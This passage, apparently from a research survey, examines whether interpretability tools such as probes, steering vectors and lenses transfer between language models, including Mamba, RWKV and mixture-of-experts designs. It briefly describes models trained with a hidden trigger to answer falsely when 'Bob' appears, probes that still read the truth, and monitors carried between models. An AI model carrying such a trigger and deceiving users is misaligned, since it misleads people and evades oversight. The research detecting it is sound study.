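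The circuits can be compared by splitting the weights leading into the detectors into two groups, those from earlier units that respond to fine patterns and those from earlier units that respond to smooth ones. Each detector combined the two groups on opposite sides. The same arrangement appeared in GoogLeNet, AlexNet, Inception-v3 and the revised ResNet-50. GoogLeNet has a narrow 1×1 step at this point that might have produced the split by itself, but some of the other networks lack that step.

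Both the feature and the circuit recur for these detectors, but it is harder to say how common this is. Both examples come from early layers, and researchers who look for a known GoogLeNet feature in other networks learn nothing about the features those networks don't share with GoogLeNet. Godfrey and colleagues tested whole layers by joining halves of separately trained networks. The joined networks kept most of their accuracy when single units were matched, but the original networks had the same architecture.

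Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms even if they encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. Recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak version. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Tools depend more on the strong version, because a probe reads a particular encoding.

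### Carrying a tool through a linear map

Even if two language models encode a concept in a similar way, a probe from one can't usually go straight into the other. Their residual streams may have different widths, and nothing makes the same concept lie along the same direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a simple translation between the two streams is enough:

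1. Give both models the same unlabelled prompts and record each model's residual stream at the last token, at the same relative depth.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the second model's vector from the first model's.
3. Build a tool on the first model, using labelled examples.
4. Pass the tool through the map and use it on the second model, without any labels from that model.

One study carried tools over between 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target models. One tool picks the best answer to a multiple-choice question, using a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Another is a probe that distinguishes positive from negative film reviews. Results were broadly similar for a direction that affects whether a model refuses requests.

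For the question-answering tool, they measured the share of the second model's own gain that the carried tool recovers:

recovery = (accuracy with carried tool − accuracy without a tool) / (accuracy with own tool − accuracy without a tool)

If a model scores 50% without a tool, 80% with its own tool and 74% with one carried over from another network, the recovery is 24/30, or 80%. A negative recovery means the carried-over tool did worse than no tool.

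| Prompts used to fit the map | Science questions (ARC), recovery | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), recovery | Film reviews, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

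With suitable prompts, the carried probes were as good as the models' own review probes, which averaged 89.5%. Random directions carried through the general map were useless. Model family made little difference once the map had suitable prompts. Size also made little difference, except on the science questions, where the two smallest source models were unreliable and every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more.

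Carrying a tool over saves more work in some cases than in others. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that reusing the science tool saves about 25 labelled questions, which a researcher could often write in an afternoon. The review probe is more useful to carry over. It needed only 10 unlabelled reviews to be 9 points more accurate than a probe built in the second model from 10 labelled ones.

### When the map has to work

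Armstrong and colleagues prove a condition under which a carried tool must match the second model's own. Suppose that a vector x in the first model corresponds to y in the second by a linear rule:

y = xA + b + noise

The rule has to hold both for the prompts used to fit the map and for those that define the tool. On average, the carried tool then differs from the second model's own tool only because of directions in which the fitting prompts varied too little to determine how to translate them.

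The map is fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Along each of the main directions in which the prompts vary, the map carries over a fraction s/(s + λ) of the tool, where s measures how much the prompts vary in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose both models have a two-dimensional stream, and the second model stores the same two numbers as the first in the opposite order. A tool that points along (0.6, 0.8) in the first model should point along (0.8, 0.6) in the second. Suppose also that λ is 1 and the prompts vary a lot along the first model's first axis (s = 99).

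| Variation along the second axis | Share of each part carried | Carried tool | Angle from the correct tool | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99%, 0% | (0, 0.59) | 53° | 0.59 |
| 9 | 99%, 90% | (0.72, 0.59) | 3° | 0.93 |
| 99 | 99%, 99% | (0.79, 0.59) | 0° | 0.99 |

If the prompts don't vary along the second axis, the map loses most of the tool, even though the two models correspond perfectly. Adding prompts that do vary along it almost completely fixes the problem, and they don't need labels.

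The coverage score c in the last column is the length of the tool after this shrinkage, divided by its original length. It limits the angle θ between the carried tool and the correct one:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The factor κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large when the rule that links them shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. In the example, κ is 1 because swapping two numbers doesn't shrink anything.

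Calculating the score requires no labels from the second model. Over more than 16,000 runs, its rank correlation with success was 0.71 on the science questions, 0.68 on the misconceptions and 0.45 on the reviews. These correlations mostly reflect differences between sets of fitting prompts. When the prompts stay the same, researchers generally can't use the score to identify which pairs of models will work best, because κ also differs between pairs. The same score can also correspond to different levels of success for different tools. With the general prompts, coverage was 0.58 for the science questions and 0.64 for the misconceptions, but recovery was 16% and 77%, respectively.

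The science result also shows how specific the prompts have to be. The general set already included 600 questions from the same science dataset, but without answers. The tool takes a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was trained on too little of that kind of variation.

### Why a map from one domain fails on another

Earlier work had found that maps between models become inaccurate when the subject changes. Armstrong and colleagues reproduced this by fitting each map on one domain and testing it on that domain and eight others. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test domain's average. At middle depth, the maps averaged 0.48 on their own domain and −1.94 on the others.

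The fitted map in the toy example can have a negative R² on a new domain. If every fitting prompt has a 1 in its second position, the map always predicts 1 for the matching number in the other model. When the true values in the new domain are 4, 5 and 6, the map is wrong by 3, 4 and 5, whereas guessing their average would be wrong by 1, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 50 and 2, so R² for this number is 1 − 50/2, or −24.

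A single map fitted on all nine domains had an average R² of 0.47, almost as good as the nine specialised maps. This supports the explanation that the maps had failed because they were extrapolating. But the combined map was also fitted on nine times as many prompts as each specialised map. When it was fitted on the same number of prompts as one specialised map, spread over all nine domains, R² was only 0.27, so a general map needs more data as well as more variety.

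Recovery is nearly complete for some tools, although even an R² of 0.48 leaves about half the variation unexplained. This is possible because a tool averages over many examples, so errors that differ randomly from prompt to prompt tend to cancel, and because only one direction has to be right. Armstrong and colleagues tested only tools of this kind, and sparse autoencoder features and circuits might need a different sort of map.

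### Agreement before and after the decision point

Results from a study six months earlier are less encouraging for late layers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models and compared their layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when problems that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. It ignores rotations, so two models can score high even if none of their units match.

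One study divided each model at its decision point, the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The study concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't.

The "decision point" is only the layer where a probe first beats chance. The model may not have decided anything by then, and the probe may be detecting how hard the question is. All the measurements were taken at the last token of the question, so "after" refers to later layers, not to the text the model writes next.

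The high score before the decision point may come largely from the shared transformer design rather than from learning. In a separate comparison, untrained models had an average similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones.

The two papers partly conflict. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated CKA at the last token and found 0.84 at middle depth, 0.85 at 90% depth and 0.76 at the final block, with no collapse. Usama and Chang's own averages of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones are hard to reconcile with 0.274. The low figure may therefore depend on how they grouped or matched layers around the decision point.

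Differences in method could explain some of the gap between the papers. Armstrong and colleagues rescaled every vector to the same length, which stops a few very long vectors from dominating the score. Their prompts came from nine domains, so two models could score well mainly by separating law from mathematics. Other measures in their paper do decline with depth. For maps fitted on a single domain, R² on that domain falls from 0.64 at a quarter of the network's depth to 0.32 at the end. There seems to be good evidence for a gradual loss of agreement, but not for a sudden one.

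The papers also measure different things. CKA summarises a whole layer, whereas a tool carried over to another network needs only one direction to correspond between the two. The question-answering and review tools worked at 75% depth, which is possible even if much else at that depth differed between models.

Like any probe, a tool carried over to another network may read information that the network doesn't use. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted correctness, only 1.5% of answers changed in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. Armstrong and colleagues used their question-answering and review tools only to read activations, so their results are compatible with this finding. A monitor could therefore carry over between two models that reason in different ways.

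Usama and Chang also looked at attention heads, the separate attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, groups of heads share keys and values. They switched off one head at a time on 30 problems the model had answered correctly. Switching off the most influential head changed 43–63% of the answers in four models they list as multi-head, but 20% in two they list as grouped-query.

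The experiment shows that models differ in how much they depend on single heads, but it is poor evidence that grouped-query attention is the reason. Three of the four "multi-head" models, two versions of Qwen2.5 and the first Gemma 2B, also appear to share keys and values between heads. That would leave one true multi-head model in the comparison, and the highest figure, 63%, would belong to a grouped-query model. If the difference between the two kinds of attention is real, circuits built around a few important heads might be harder to find in newer models.

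### Models with a running state

Mamba and RWKV are language models that replace standard attention with recurrence. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and can attend to any of them. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size state and updates it at every token. Mamba is a state-space model whose update depends on the input, which lets it keep some information and discard the rest.

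Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three transformer techniques on these models. The tuned lens worked with almost no changes. As in transformers, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The lens could carry over because both recurrent designs have a residual stream and normalise it in the same place as most newer transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the input token, because the Mamba models use the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out.

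Probes also carried over to Mamba. Paulo and colleagues trained versions of Mamba to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered truthfully, could still find the right answer in the "Bob" prompts. On harder questions than those used in training, they scored above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Steering through the residual stream also worked, though often less strongly than in transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to the running state. They could make RWKV tell a story in French by adding a vector to its state once, just before the reply, whereas ordinary steering adds the vector at every token. Combining the two methods helped only slightly,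 probably because changes to the residual stream already alter the state.

Other techniques needed more changes. In transformers, the Jacobian lens reveals intermediate concepts, such as Washington when a question asks what lies north of the state with the Space Needle. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) searched for such concepts in Mamba's recurrent state and residual stream. It found that they can be recovered from recurrent models and that they persist. Whether editing a concept changed the model's answer depended on the task, the kind of edit and its location. The researchers had to modify the original editing method, and the new version worked better on all five models where they compared the two.

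A technique can also carry over when only part of the circuit it found does. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. In transformers, the outputs of the fully connected steps matter at the last token of the person's name, in the early and middle layers. Mamba also has important activations there, but the study found no component that specialises in that position. The outputs of Mamba's state-space step matter only later, much like attention in GPT models.

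Tracing the influence of individual tokens is harder still. As *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) points out, a transformer has an explicit attention weight for every pair of tokens, while a state-space model passes information along implicitly through its state. Consider a state of one number that halves at each step before the next token adds its own value:

s_t = 0.5 s_{t−1} + x_t

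| Values added by three tokens | State after each token | Contributions to the final state |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 8, 0, 1 | 8, 4, 3 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

All three sequences end with a state of 3, so the final state can't show which token mattered. A researcher who records every update can still calculate each token's contribution, as in the last column. Real states contain many numbers and can store information about some tokens separately, but Mamba's rate of forgetting changes with the input. Changing one token can therefore alter how much information the state retains about earlier tokens, so a simple sum of contributions no longer predicts the result.

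A compressed state might also lead the model to store several concepts together. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to match features between a state-space model and a transformer, and found that only 0.02% of them diverged. The pattern among these few was consistent with the recurrent state storing unrelated concepts together in certain rigid grammatical contexts. The percentage must depend on how similar two features have to be to count as a match, but it suggests that the two architectures differ more in how they move information than in the concepts they learn.

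### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent transformers are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses which fully connected blocks, or experts, process each token. Tigges and colleagues found that techniques for reading one unit at a time can still work on these models.

Patching is more difficult because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a change at one layer can make later routers choose different experts, so the final answer reflects both the patched activation and the new route. Researchers could hold the original route fixed to separate the two effects, but the model might never perform the resulting computation by itself. The number of possible routes also makes circuits harder to find, since a layer can have from 8 to more than 256 experts.
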